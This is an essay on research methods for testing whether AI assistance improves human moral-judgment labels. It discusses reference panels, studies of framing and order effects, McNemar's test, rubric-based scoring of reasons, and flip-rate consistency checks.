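Researchers can also show raters both sides together without a verdict, so that raters have no single recommendation to follow. In a similar condition in the study by Recchia and colleagues, participants moved less towards the model's answer. Researchers should randomise the order of the two sides. If 62% of raters choose "permissible" when the case for it comes last and 48% when it comes first, many are following whichever case they read last. If the order makes little difference but the labels differ from those of unassisted raters, the arguments are a more likely cause. The assistant can still favour one side by arguing it better, so the same independent group should rate both cases. Presenting two sides also makes a question look open, which is reasonable for the tipping post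 but could mislead raters about an act that almost everyone rightly condemns.

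## Agreement with expert and deliberative panels

Switching which side the assistant supports shows how much the labels depend on it, but not whether it improves them. Researchers can test for improvement by comparing the labels with the verdicts of a reference panel of experts or deliberating citizens. The result depends on who sits on the panel, and philosophers have long disputed whether anyone is specially qualified to serve on one.

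### Choosing a panel

Suppose the labels concern medical questions, such as whether doctors may withdraw treatment from an unconscious patient. Researchers could recruit moral philosophers, clinical ethicists (who advise hospital staff on such decisions), relatives who have faced one, or citizens who study and discuss the cases.

| Panel | What it brings | Meaning of "better" it can serve | Main weakness |
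|---|---|---|---|
| Moral philosophers | Practice with moral concepts and arguments | Closer to moral truth, if moral expertise exists | No track record to select them by |
| Practitioners | Knowledge of the law, the procedures and many similar cases | Closer to moral truth, on cases in their own field | May mistake professional custom for ethics |
| People with experience of the situation | Facts that outsiders miss | Closer to considered judgment, by informing it | Often have a stake in the answer |
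| Deliberating citizens | Time, information and a range of views | Closer to what raters from the same population would think on reflection | Pressure to conform |

None of these panels measures current public opinion well, because panelists may change their minds as they study and discuss a case. A survey is better for that. A panel also can't show what a particular rater would conclude on reflection. Researchers would have to follow up with that rater to find out.

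Practitioners' verdicts also depend on which practitioners the researchers ask. *Bioethicists Today* (2024) surveyed 824 US bioethicists and found that their general moral commitments predicted their views on particular issues. Those views differed in important ways from the US public's and, according to *Bridging the Gap Between Bioethicists and the Public* (2024), also differed from clinicians'. Assistance could therefore look helpful to a panel of bioethicists and harmful to a panel of doctors, and the disagreement wouldn't show which panel is right.

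For the tipping post, the people with experience would be restaurant staff, who know how much work a pickup order takes and who shares the tips. But they also gain when customers tip, so they fail Rawls's condition that a judge should have nothing to gain. It may be better to have them tell the panel the facts and let others give the verdict.

### The dispute over moral expertise

In the mid-twentieth century, several leading philosophers denied that their subject could tell people what to do. A. J. Ayer thought that moral judgments express attitudes and cannot be true or false. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong.

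Singer (1972), in *Moral Experts*, argued that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments well, and has plenty of time, should reach a soundly based conclusion more often than someone who doesn't. To show how hard moral questions can be, he described someone deciding whether to eat meat. The person needs facts about animals' capacity to suffer, farming methods, human health and the food supply. They must then work out which facts matter, combine these with their moral views, and allow for the possibility that liking meat biases them.

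Gilbert Ryle held that knowing right from wrong involves caring about it, so an honest person is not an expert in anything. Singer replied that honesty is often simple, but that deciding what to do when values conflict takes thought, as when a rich man overpays you and you could either tell him or give the money to famine relief.

Researchers can give anyone two of the advantages Singer lists, information and time, by briefing them properly and paying them for an afternoon. Only familiarity with moral concepts and arguments is special to philosophers. Singer's argument therefore supports a well-prepared panel of citizens almost as much as a panel of philosophers.

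*Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* (2011) considers four common objections to moral expertise: that philosophers disagree radically, that nobody can clearly identify the experts, that morality is not objective enough for expertise, and that ordinary people don't follow experts' advice. It rejects all four. Its own objection is that modern moral philosophy treats even a developed theory as ultimately anchored in common-sense morality. If so, philosophers start from the same judgments as everyone else.

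The problem of identifying experts is harder to dismiss for researchers who have to recruit a panel. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020) point out in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise* that a tennis player wins or loses and a chemist's experiment succeeds or fails, but moral judgment has no such test. Researchers therefore have to select philosophers by degrees and job titles, which are evidence of training but not of good judgment.

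People readily defer to experts on most subjects but are suspicious of doing so on moral ones. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains this as suspicion of deferring to someone no better placed to know than oneself. On that view, a panel's disagreement with a rater gives the rater reason to reconsider but doesn't prove that the rater made a mistake.

### Framing and order effects among philosophers

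If philosophers had reliable moral judgment, irrelevant changes of wording should affect them less than they affect other people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, comparing 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had them in other subjects. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read the same options described by how many people would die. Others read a similar scenario about a nuclear accident.

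| Share choosing the risky option | "Die" wording | "Saved" wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% | 40 points |

The philosophers were no less affected than the others. Their difference was slightly larger, but not statistically significantly so. Those who claimed expertise on framing effects, or who said they had held a stable opinion on the issue beforehand, were no less affected either.

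Participants also judged two versions of the trolley problem. Of all participants, 24% rated using a switch and pushing a man to his death as morally equivalent when the switch version came first, and 45% did when it came second. Philosophers were again about as susceptible to the order as the others.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to reflect, consider arguments on both sides and imagine other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took longer to answer (the median time on the first disease or nuclear scenario rose from 45 to 77 seconds), but the framing and order effects were no smaller. The result shows that half a minute of extra thought doesn't remove these effects, but not whether an afternoon of discussion would.

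Schwitzgebel and Cushman argue against the explanation that participants rationally read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". If they had, the wording should have had the same effect on the second scenario each person read as on the first. Instead, answers to the second scenario moved towards those given to the opposite wording when it came first. Experts should also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

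A later experiment produced slightly more favorable results for philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. Across all five, framing influenced both groups, and the difference between the groups was not significant. In one scenario, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that draws it towards a fisherman. Whether the question mentioned saving the swimmers or killing the fisherman significantly affected only laypeople. Wiegmann later acknowledged that this result would not remain significant after correcting for testing several scenarios. Horvath and Wiegmann say that nobody can predict without experiments where philosophers will have an advantage.

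These experiments undermine the idea that philosophers' quick verdicts are especially trustworthy. They matter less for Singer's argument, which is about what people conclude after gathering facts and thinking them through. They also suggest showing each panel member the posts in a different random order, so that order effects tend to cancel out across the panel. The wording of the tipping post is harder to correct for, because every member reads the poster's own version of events. The researchers could give half of the panel a neutral summary instead and check whether the two halves reach different verdicts.

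### What discussion does to a panel

Discussion can bring out facts and arguments that some panel members had missed, but it can also make people follow the group. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about 60 people in Colorado discuss climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups. The groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal, and those from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Members of each group also disagreed less with each other afterwards, even in anonymous answers.

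At America in One Room, a much larger event in 2019, more than 500 US voters spent a long weekend in politically mixed groups with moderators, briefing papers and experts to question. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most. The mixed membership and balanced information probably explain much of the contrast with Colorado. Neither result shows that people's judgments improved, because a group can converge on a worse view as easily as a better one.

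Some of the agreement in a discussion is also insincere. In the conformity experiment by Venerina and colleagues, people facing a unanimous human majority often gave one answer aloud and another in private. A show of hands at the end of a panel meeting would record many such insincere answers. Private voting removes them, but it doesn't undo sincere changes of opinion, as the Colorado groups show.

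### A procedure for the panel

The following procedure keeps the benefits of discussion while making its influence visible.

1. Each member reads the post alone and records a private label with a short reason.
2. Members discuss the post in a group of about six with mixed views. A moderator makes sure that the group hears the case for each verdict, including those that only one person chose.
3. Each member votes again in private. The majority of these votes is the panel's verdict, and the researchers report the split as well.
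4. A second group, which has no contact with the first, repeats the process on some of the posts.

Researchers should keep the panel's votes from before and after its discussion and calculate the result with each. If assistance looks helpful only with the later votes, they should check whether one persuasive member changed the verdicts. A second panel is useful because the six members of a panel are no longer independent judges once they have talked to one another. Agreement between two separate panels is better evidence than unanimity within one.

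Panel members must not see the AI's material. If they read the same considerations as the assisted raters, they become assisted raters too, and agreement between the two groups says little about whether the assistance improved the labels. They also shouldn't see the raters' labels or know which posts the assisted and unassisted arms disagreed on. If the study asks them to choose between two labels, they should not know which arm produced each one, because their opinion of AI could decide their vote. The researchers should also randomise which label comes first.

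Researchers also need a ceiling for agreement with the panel, which is the score a typical member would get. For a panel of six, they compare each member's label with the majority of the other five and average the results. If that average is 0.78 and assisted raters score 0.70 against the same five-person majorities, the raters are 0.08 short of a typical member, although they are 0.30 short of perfect agreement.

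Discussion makes members of the same group more alike, so the ceiling has to come from their first votes or from comparing members of one group with the majority of another. A rater who is good at guessing the typical view can beat this ceiling, because a majority is steadier than any one member. Raters who scored 0.85 would be better than most members at matching the panel, but not necessarily better at ethics.

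### The paired comparison

Suppose the assisted and unassisted arms label the same 400 posts as "at fault" or "not at fault", and the researchers take the majority label from each arm. The arms' labels differ on 80 posts. The panel agrees with the assisted arm on 50 of these and with the unassisted arm on the other 30. The assisted arm agrees with the panel on 20 more posts overall, a gain of 20 / 400, or 5 percentage points.

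If assistance made no difference, the 80 disputed posts should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of disputed posts on which the panel sides with each arm. The result is (50 − 30)² / 80 = 5.0, and the probability (p) of a split at least this uneven arising by chance is about 0.025. An exact coin-toss calculation gives about 0.03. The 95% interval for the gain is roughly 0.6 to 9.4 points, so assistance probably helped by the panel's standard, but the benefit could be tiny.

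Having both arms label the same posts makes the test more sensitive. If they had labelled two different sets of 400 posts and scored 70% and 65%, the margin of error would have been about 6.5 points instead of 4.4, and the 5-point gain would not have been significant.

The test assumes that the posts are independent of one another, which is often untrue of real data. Zhu and Lazar used a similar test on pairs of scoring criteria that made roughly the same moral point, one written by a philosopher and one by a model. They checked whether the same AI response met both. In 5,181 pairs, the response met only the model's version 651 times and only the philosopher's version 236 times, a difference of 8.0 percentage points. They calculated a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁵. But the pairs come from only 100 dilemmas and 11 models, so many of them are closely related, and the real uncertainty must be larger than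 the p-value implies. The direction of the result is still convincing, because all 11 models showed it.

### Judging only the disputed posts

A panel's time is expensive, but in this example the panel needs to judge only 80 posts to estimate the gain. Both arms gave the same label on the other 320, so the panel's verdict on those would change both scores equally.

The saving has a cost, because the 80 posts do not show how well either arm did overall. If the panel would agree with the shared label on k of the 320 posts, the scores are

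assisted = (k + 50) / 400

unassisted = (k + 30) / 400

If k is 230, the scores are 70% and 65%. But k could be anything from 0 to 320, so the assisted score could be between 12.5% and 92.5%. The researchers would know that assistance helped by the panel's standard, but not whether the labels were good enough to use or how either arm compared with the ceiling.

A random sample of the undisputed posts solves this. If the panel judges 60 of them and agrees with the shared label on 43, k is about 43/60 × 320, or 229. Mixing these posts with the disputed ones also keeps panel members from guessing that every post is disputed. The sample can also reveal mistakes that both arms made, which a study of only disputed posts would miss.

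### When the panel is wrong

Suppose that every post has a correct label and that the panel gets it wrong with probability e, whichever arm is right. Of the disputed posts, let A be the number on which the assisted raters are right, and B the number on which the unassisted raters are right. The panel sides with the assisted raters when they are right and it judges correctly, or when they are wrong and it makes a mistake:

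panel sides with assisted = A(1 − e) + Be

panel sides with unassisted = B(1 − e) + Ae

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

observed difference = (A − B)(1 − 2e)

Independent mistakes by the panel shrink the difference by the factor 1 − 2e, where e is the panel's error rate, but do not reverse it as long as the panel is right more than half the time. If e is 0.1, the factor is 0.8, and an observed gain of 5 points suggests a true gain of 5 / 0.8, or 6.25. If e is 0.2, the true gain would be about 8.3 points. This correction widens the margin of error by the same proportion, so it can't turn an insignificant result into a significant one. Researchers also have to guess e, which is probably higher on disputed posts because those are likely to be the hard ones.

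Mistakes that the panel shares with the AI are much more dangerous. Suppose the assisted raters agree with the AI on all 80 disputed posts, and the AI is right on exactly 40, so assistance has no benefit. Suppose also that the panel errs on 10% of the posts where the AI is right and 35% of those where the AI is wrong, because some members find the same bad arguments convincing.

- Panel sides with assisted raters: 40 × 0.90 + 40 × 0.35 = 50
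- Panel sides with unassisted raters: 40 × 0.65 + 40 × 0.10 = 30

This split matches the earlier one, with the same 5-point gain and p of 0.025, but none of the gain is real. More posts would make the false result look more certain.

A panel may share the AI's mistakes because a member secretly consulted a chatbot, because the poster's one-sided story misled both people and models, or because philosophers favour arguments that models learned from philosophers' writing. A second panel with a different background offers a partial check. If philosophers judge the assisted raters' labels to be better but well-briefed citizens do not, the gain may come from a way of thinking the philosophers share with the AI. If both panels find a gain, that explanation is less likely, although the poster's story could still have misled everyone.

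### Scoring reasons instead of verdicts

A panel may stay divided on some posts however long it talks, but it can still judge how well a rater reasoned. Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, notes that university teachers likewise grade ethics essays on the quality of the argument, not on whether they agree with the conclusion.

Researchers who evaluate AI have been slower to take this up. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared verdicts with a reference standard, 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, and only 10 asked whether the verdicts were within reasonable bounds. Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree on most complex moral problems, so evaluators should ask whether a verdict falls in an acceptable range and rests on adequate reasons. *Position*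 (2026), a review of evaluations of AI moral reasoning, similarly complains that existing tests mainly measure whether models reproduce the distribution of human values.

*MoReBench* (2025) is the most developed attempt to score reasons. For it, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 moral scenarios. Each criterion describes one thing a response should do or avoid and has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A second expert reviewed each set of criteria. A simplified set for the tipping post might look like this.

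| Criterion | Weight | Does the rater's explanation do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that the poster used no table service | +2 | Yes |
| Considers the staff who packed the order | +3 | Yes |
| Separates whether tipping is customary from whether it is a duty | +2 | No |
| Invents facts about the staff's wages | −3 | No |

If an avoided fault counts as a success, the explanation scores 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 out of 10, and it could get the same score with either verdict.

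When two experts independently checked which criteria AI responses had met, their kappa was 0.75, which is high for moral material. Such agreement is easier to reach because they only had to decide whether a response contained a given point, and it doesn't show that the criteria were the right ones.

The developers also tested whether the criteria favoured one side. For 30 scenarios, one group of experts wrote good arguments for a randomly chosen conclusion, and another group wrote good arguments for the opposite one. The average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly, but with only 30 scenarios the test could have missed a bias of several points. The test is still useful for any set of criteria, and researchers should repeat it on their own posts before they score raters.

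The absolute scores mean little, because they depend heavily on how the experts phrased the criteria. Zhu and Lazar had one model check 11,450 of the human-written criteria against the benchmark's rule that criteria should not be too specific. That model proposed rewrites, and a second model reviewed them. The two models changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 tested models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Letting models loosen the criteria used to mark models is not ideal, but the size of the change shows that a score of 70 is not by itself evidence of poor reasoning. Researchers should compare assisted and unassisted raters on the same criteria, and settle the wording before they see any explanations.

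Another method is to show judges two explanations and ask which is better. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) had 586 members of the public compare answers to 12 new scenarios. The answers came from philosophers, laypeople and six language models that are now old. The judges compared how well the answers identified the morally important features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and recognised missing information. The philosophers did not score significantly higher than the laypeople on any of these five criteria.

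This may mean philosophers reason no better than laypeople about everyday conflicts, or that lay judges can't recognise what philosophers do better. Kilov and colleagues also selected the best of several answers to each scenario, so the laypeople's entries were better than typical lay answers. They acknowledge that stylistic differences between human and AI answers may have swayed the judges. A panel that scores explanations from assisted raters has the same problem, because AI phrasing could reveal which arm an explanation came from or make it sound more authoritative. An editor who doesn't know the study's purpose could rewrite all the explanations in one plain style.

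The greatest risk is that raters copy their reasons from the assistant. Even small models can list most of what philosophers consider relevant, so a rater who pastes the list into an explanation will meet many criteria without thinking about them. Longer answers also tend to meet more criteria, which is why *MoReBench* has a second score that penalises length. Using an AI to mark the explanations would also add a risk, because it could make the same mistakes as the assistant.

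A length limit helps a little, but researchers can learn more by taking away the assistant's text and then changing the case. For example, they could tell the rater that the restaurant adds a service charge to pickup orders, and ask whether that changes the verdict and why. A rater who understood why the staff's pay mattered should be able to say what the charge changes, but one who copied the point will often have nothing to add. The panel can score these answers in the same way, without knowing which raters had assistance.

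## Checking labels for consistency across time, wording and order

Researchers can compare a rater's labels with the same rater's labels on other occasions, which requires neither a panel's judgment nor an answer key. If one person finds the tipping poster at fault this week and not at fault next week, and nothing relevant has changed, at least one label is wrong. The flip rate is the share of cases that a rater labels differently across two presentations.

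### Six kinds of pair

| Check | First presentation | Second presentation | Inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The tipping post | The same post a week later | "At fault", then "not at fault" |
| Wording | The post, plus the fact that 20% of pickup customers tip | The post, plus the fact that 80% of them do not | Different labels |
| Order | The tipping post after a post about stiffing a waiter | The tipping post before it | Different labels for the tipping post |
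| Irrelevant details | Tom collects noodles | Maria collects a pizza | Different labels |
| Cycles | Not tipping is worse than arriving late, and arriving late is worse than forgetting a birthday | Not tipping against forgetting a birthday | Forgetting the birthday is worse |
| Principle | The rater states that a custom never creates a duty | A guest ignores the custom of bringing a gift | The guest did wrong because of the custom |

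The first four checks produce a flip rate. The check for cycles works only when raters compare items, but it doesn't require them to label anything twice, so *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes it as a measure of self-agreement that takes less labelling. Each cycle contains at least one mistake in three comparisons, so if a share c of separate triples of posts produces a cycle, at least c/3 of the comparisons are wrong. A rater answering at random would produce cycles in a quarter of triples (2 of the 8 possible patterns), so a cycle rate near 25% means the comparisons are close to worthless.

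The principle check is the least conclusive. When a label conflicts with a principle the rater has stated, one of them has to change, but the conflict doesn't show which. Rawls expected people to revise their principles in some cases and their judgments in others. Raters also state principles carelessly, and may say "never" when they mean "hardly ever".

### From flips to errors

Suppose a rater labels n posts twice, in presentations that really are equivalent, and the labels differ on a fraction d of the posts. Both presentations of a post have the same correct label, so on each of those dn posts exactly one of the two labels is wrong. On the remaining posts, the labels are either both right or both wrong. At least dn of the 2n labels are therefore wrong:

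error rate ≥ dn / 2n = d/2

A flip rate of 20% implies that at least 10% of the labels are wrong. The actual figure could be as high as 90%, because the check doesn't show whether the labels that stayed the same were correct. Even a rater who flipped on every post would be wrong only half the time. Andow (2016) makes the same point about moral intuitions in *Reliable but not home free?*, arguing that inconsistency alone can never show that they are wrong more often than right.

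More repetitions can raise the lower bound on the error rate. If a rater labels the same post ten times and says "at fault" eight times, at least two of the ten labels are wrong. Estimating the error rate itself takes an extra assumption. If a rater's two labels for a post were each wrong with probability e, independently of each other, the flip rate would be 2e(1 − e), and a flip rate of 20% would mean an error rate of about 11%. Raters often repeat their mistakes, so the true error rate is probably higher.

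The bound also assumes that when a rater's two labels differ, one of them must be wrong. But raters forced to choose between two equally bad acts can pick a different one each time without making a mistake, so the form should let them mark the acts as equal. Whether a flip is an error also depends on what "better" means. If it means closer to the rater's considered judgment, a flip shows that at least one label departs from what the rater would say on reflection. If the labels are meant to record public opinion, flips may do little harm, because the total stays the same when seven raters switch to "at fault" and seven switch away.

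### Consistent and wrong

A low flip rate doesn't imply a low error rate. Suppose an unassisted rater flips on 15% of posts and mislabels 20%. The rater then starts copying an assistant on 60% of posts. The assistant gives each post the same verdict every time and is wrong on 30% of posts. If the rater copies on the same posts each time and those posts are typical, the flip rate falls to 6% while the error rate rises to 26%.

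| | Flip rate | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 15% | 7.5% | 20% |
| Copying on 60% of posts | 6% | 3% | 26% |
| Copying on every post | 0% | 0% | 30% |

The labels get steadily more consistent and steadily worse.

Some annotation software ranks annotators partly by consistency. The tool in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) scores annotators by a weighted combination of their agreement with themselves and their average agreement with others. This is sensible when people work alone. But if they share an AI assistant, an annotator who always copies it may get the highest score, because copying raises both kinds of agreement.

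Unusually high consistency can be a warning sign that a rater used a chatbot. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments, labeled each segment's role in the story, and repeated the work months later. The reader cut the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. Language models from three families did the same task, and their repeated runs were more alike. Shvets suggests that human annotations as stable as a model's may have come from a model. One reader and three myths are too few to set a threshold, but researchers can look for chatbot use in the unassisted arm by measuring how often people normally change their labels and looking closely at raters who never do.

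### How often people change their labels

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as their number of children, the years of life they stood to gain and their past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, six of which appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make repeated choices harder to recognise. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated choice differed from the person's usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. Answers were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient.

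*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with a similar design, found that people were much less consistent on difficult choices. It ran up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 30 people in one experiment and 82 in another. On controversial choices, people departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time. On uncontroversial choices in the larger experiment, they did so about 1% of the time or less. Misclicks don't explain the difference, because a window in that experiment asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases.

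These percentages compare each answer with the person's usual one, so they differ slightly from flip rates, which compare two answers directly. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give different answers to two randomly chosen presentations 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time. Researchers who compare their own two-session flip rate with the 14% would wrongly conclude that their raters were unusually erratic.

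*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) reports a true flip rate, because the same people gave ratings in two sessions. The 288 participants rated six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, on a scale from 1 to 7, and rated them again six to eight days later with new names for the characters. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. On average, 49% of ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The percentage that crossed ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. The correlation is similar to those for other moral questionnaires, so dilemmas about killing don't seem to be a special case.

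The reversals were also spread across many people. About 54% of participants reversed at least one of their six judgments, but only about 5% reversed three or more. A labelling project with similar raters couldn't eliminate reversals by dismissing a few erratic ones.

Raters can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of AI responses were, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. They rated the repeated pairs highly consistently, but agreed little with each other on overall similarity (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37). If raters of the tipping post showed the same pattern, it would suggest that they hold different settled views rather than guessing.

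### Wording effects and ordinary noise

People sometimes change their answers even when the question stays the same, so a changed label after rewording doesn't by itself show that the wording mattered. Suppose 20% of raters change their label when they see the tipping post again in different words a week later. If 14% of a second group change theirs after seeing the original wording twice, only the 6-point difference is evidence of a wording effect. The d/2 bound still uses the full 20%, because it counts every change regardless of cause.

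Researchers should randomly assign many raters to each of the two groups. With 200 raters per group and one post per rater, the margin of error on the 6-point difference is about 7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 per group, the margin is about 3 points.

Raters are more likely to recognise an identical post than a reworded one, and so to repeat their old answer. This can make the noise look smaller and the wording effect larger. To reduce this bias, researchers can give both groups the same superficial changes, such as a new name and a different meal, and vary the wording under test in only one group.

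Many experiments have tested whether wording affects moral judgments. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 109 articles with 49,564 participants. The experiments described the same options positively or negatively, for instance as lives saved or lives lost. When different people saw the two versions, their answers differed by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. The published results probably exaggerate the effect, since small studies that found little seem to be missing and suspiciously many results are just barely statistically significant. After a correction, the estimate fell to 0.22. The uncorrected effect was only slightly smaller when no lives were at stake (0.43 against 0.51), so wording may also affect labels for everyday questions, such as those about tipping.

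Order effects seem to depend heavily on the case. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, presented five versions of the trolley problem, starting with either the most or the least acceptable way of saving the five people. In the version with a switch, 32% said that the agent should not act when the most acceptable case came first, and 68% said so when the least acceptable came first. For pushing a man off the footbridge, the figures were 76% and 80%, which did not differ significantly. Each group had only 25 people, so the effect sizes are rough. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects among philosophers too. Order checks that use only posts on which raters have firm views will miss most order effects.

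### Sinnott-Armstrong and Demaree-Cotton

Philosophers dispute how much these effects matter. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that moral intuitions are unreliable where framing affects them. He concluded that, because framing affects them in many circumstances and people ought to know this, people are not entitled to trust their intuitions in those circumstances without support from other beliefs. This challenges moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without such support.

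In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) accepts that an unreliable intuition is not justified by itself. But she argues that a framing effect can be real and still too small to make intuitions unreliable, so Sinnott-Armstrong needs to show how likely a frame is to change someone's judgment. She estimated this likelihood from the difference between groups. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron, participants read about a man who lies to a stranger or a friend to sell a car that he knows may break down. Lying to the friend was judged worse by 88% of participants who read the stranger version first and 66% of those who read the friend version first. Demaree-Cotton infers that reversing the order would have changed 22% of judgments and left the other 78% the same.

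Across the studies she collected, an average of about 80% of judgments would stay the same if the wording or order changed. Sinnott-Armstrong had said that a belief is not justified if its chance of error is as high as 45%, and the 20% that would change is well below that. She also expects everyday judgments to be more stable, because most of the studies used strange dilemmas that people have no strong opinion about.

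Andow replied that consistency is not reliability, since people can give the same wrong answer under every frame. The 80% therefore can't be the share of judgments that are correct. He also pointed out that framing can change how strongly people hold a judgment without reversing it. For example, an average rating on a six-point scale might move from 1.2 to 2.5 without crossing the midpoint. A flip rate wouldn't measure this change, although a weaker conviction may matter when the rater has to weigh it against something else.

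McDonald and colleagues raise a statistical objection: a difference between two groups isn't the chance that a randomly chosen person would change their mind. It measures only the net movement, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. If shares F₁ and F₂ of two similar groups give a certain answer, the share of people who would answer differently under the two frames lies between

|F₁ − F₂| and the smaller of F₁ + F₂ and 2 − F₁ − F₂

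In the car experiment, anywhere from 22% to 46% of judgments could change, so between 54% and 78% would stay the same. Demaree-Cotton's method gives the highest possible share of unchanged judgments because it assumes that nobody switches in the opposite direction to the overall shift. If 50% of raters chose "at fault" under each of two wordings, her method would give a figure of 100%, even though every rater might have switched.

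An experiment in her own table shows how this could happen. In it, a person can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among non-philosophers, 19% said the shooter was obliged to do it when the story was about "you", and 53% when it was about "Jim". Among philosophers, the figures were 36% and 9%. A sample with equal numbers of both groups would have shown 27.5% for "you" and 31% for "Jim", and a researcher might have concluded that the frame hardly mattered.

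Researchers have to show the same people both versions to find flips that cancel out in the group average. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. Some of the flips in such studies are ordinary noise, so the studies also need a group that sees the same version twice.

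The objection seems right, and it makes 80% an optimistic estimate of how many judgments stay the same. It doesn't settle the philosophical dispute, because how much unreliability to accept is a normative question, and McDonald and colleagues think the answer depends on the stakes. A labelling project can set its own limit. If one label in five depends on how a post is worded, a model trained on those labels will partly learn to respond to the wording.

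### Deciding what is irrelevant

These checks assume that the difference between the two presentations doesn't matter morally, and someone has to judge whether that is true. Demaree-Cotton doubts that replacing "Jim" with "you" is irrelevant, because people know their own motives and abilities, and how they would feel afterwards, but know none of this about Jim. If she is right, people who answer the two versions differently haven't made a mistake, because they have noticed a relevant difference.

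Small changes to the question can also matter. *Wording effects in moral judgments* tested four adjectives on 15 short stories and found that people were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". A rater who calls the untipped order wrong but not blameworthy is probably drawing a sensible distinction. Changing the name from Tom to Maria seems harmless in the tipping post, but some raters would say it changes the risk in a post about walking home alone at night.

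Researchers can reduce the problem by asking a separate group, before any labelling, whether the difference between two versions could justify different labels. The group should include people with different moral outlooks, and researchers should drop any pair that more than a few of them question. This reintroduces other people's moral judgment, but people can agree much more easily that a name is irrelevant than on who was in the wrong.

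Researchers can also show raters both versions together. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. In the first round, 62% of the paired answers were inconsistent. That figure counts any difference, even between 5 and 6, so it is not comparable with the flip rates above. The average gap was about one point. Inconsistency scores then fell by 23% in the group that judged the cases again one at a time, and by 38% in the group that saw each pair on one screen. A third group also saw its earlier answers and was asked whether they were consistent. Its scores fell by 48%, which was not significantly better than 38%. Across all three groups, 30% of the inconsistent answers stayed exactly as inconsistent as before.

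People try to treat like cases alike when they can see them side by side, but many differences between their answers remain, including some they openly recognised as inconsistent. Greater consistency doesn't show that their answers improved, since a person can become consistent by giving up the better of two answers.

The side-by-side answer is also not always the natural one to trust. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. Participants rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the acts separately, but as better when they judged them together. Judging the acts together may make people notice the number of lives saved, or give that number too much weight. AI developers collect both single ratings and comparisons, and assistance could seem to help with one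 and not the other.

Someone other than the original rater should probably check the labels for inconsistencies. In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, with 814 and 1,623 people, and found that people spot inconsistency more readily in others' judgments than in their own.

### Running the checks on assisted raters

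The assistant needs to write new material for each version of a post. If raters see the same list of considerations with both versions, the shared list will make their labels more consistent, and the check will overstate how much assistance helps. In ordinary work, the assistant would read the same version as the rater, and the wording might sway it too. Researchers should therefore record the assistant's verdict on each version, and ask for one separately if it only lists considerations.

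Suppose two groups label 200 posts in two equivalent wordings, and the assistant changes its verdict on 30 of them.

| | Flips where the assistant's verdict stayed the same (170 posts) | Flips where it changed (30 posts) | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted raters | 24 (14%) | 6 (20%) | 30 (15%) |
| Assisted raters | 10 (6%) | 20 (67%) | 30 (15%) |

Assistance affected consistency even though the overall flip rates are identical. The raters largely replaced their own inconsistencies with the assistant's. Even the apparent improvement on the 170 posts may just be copying. The unassisted row is essential because posts that the assistant labels inconsistently may also be harder for people.

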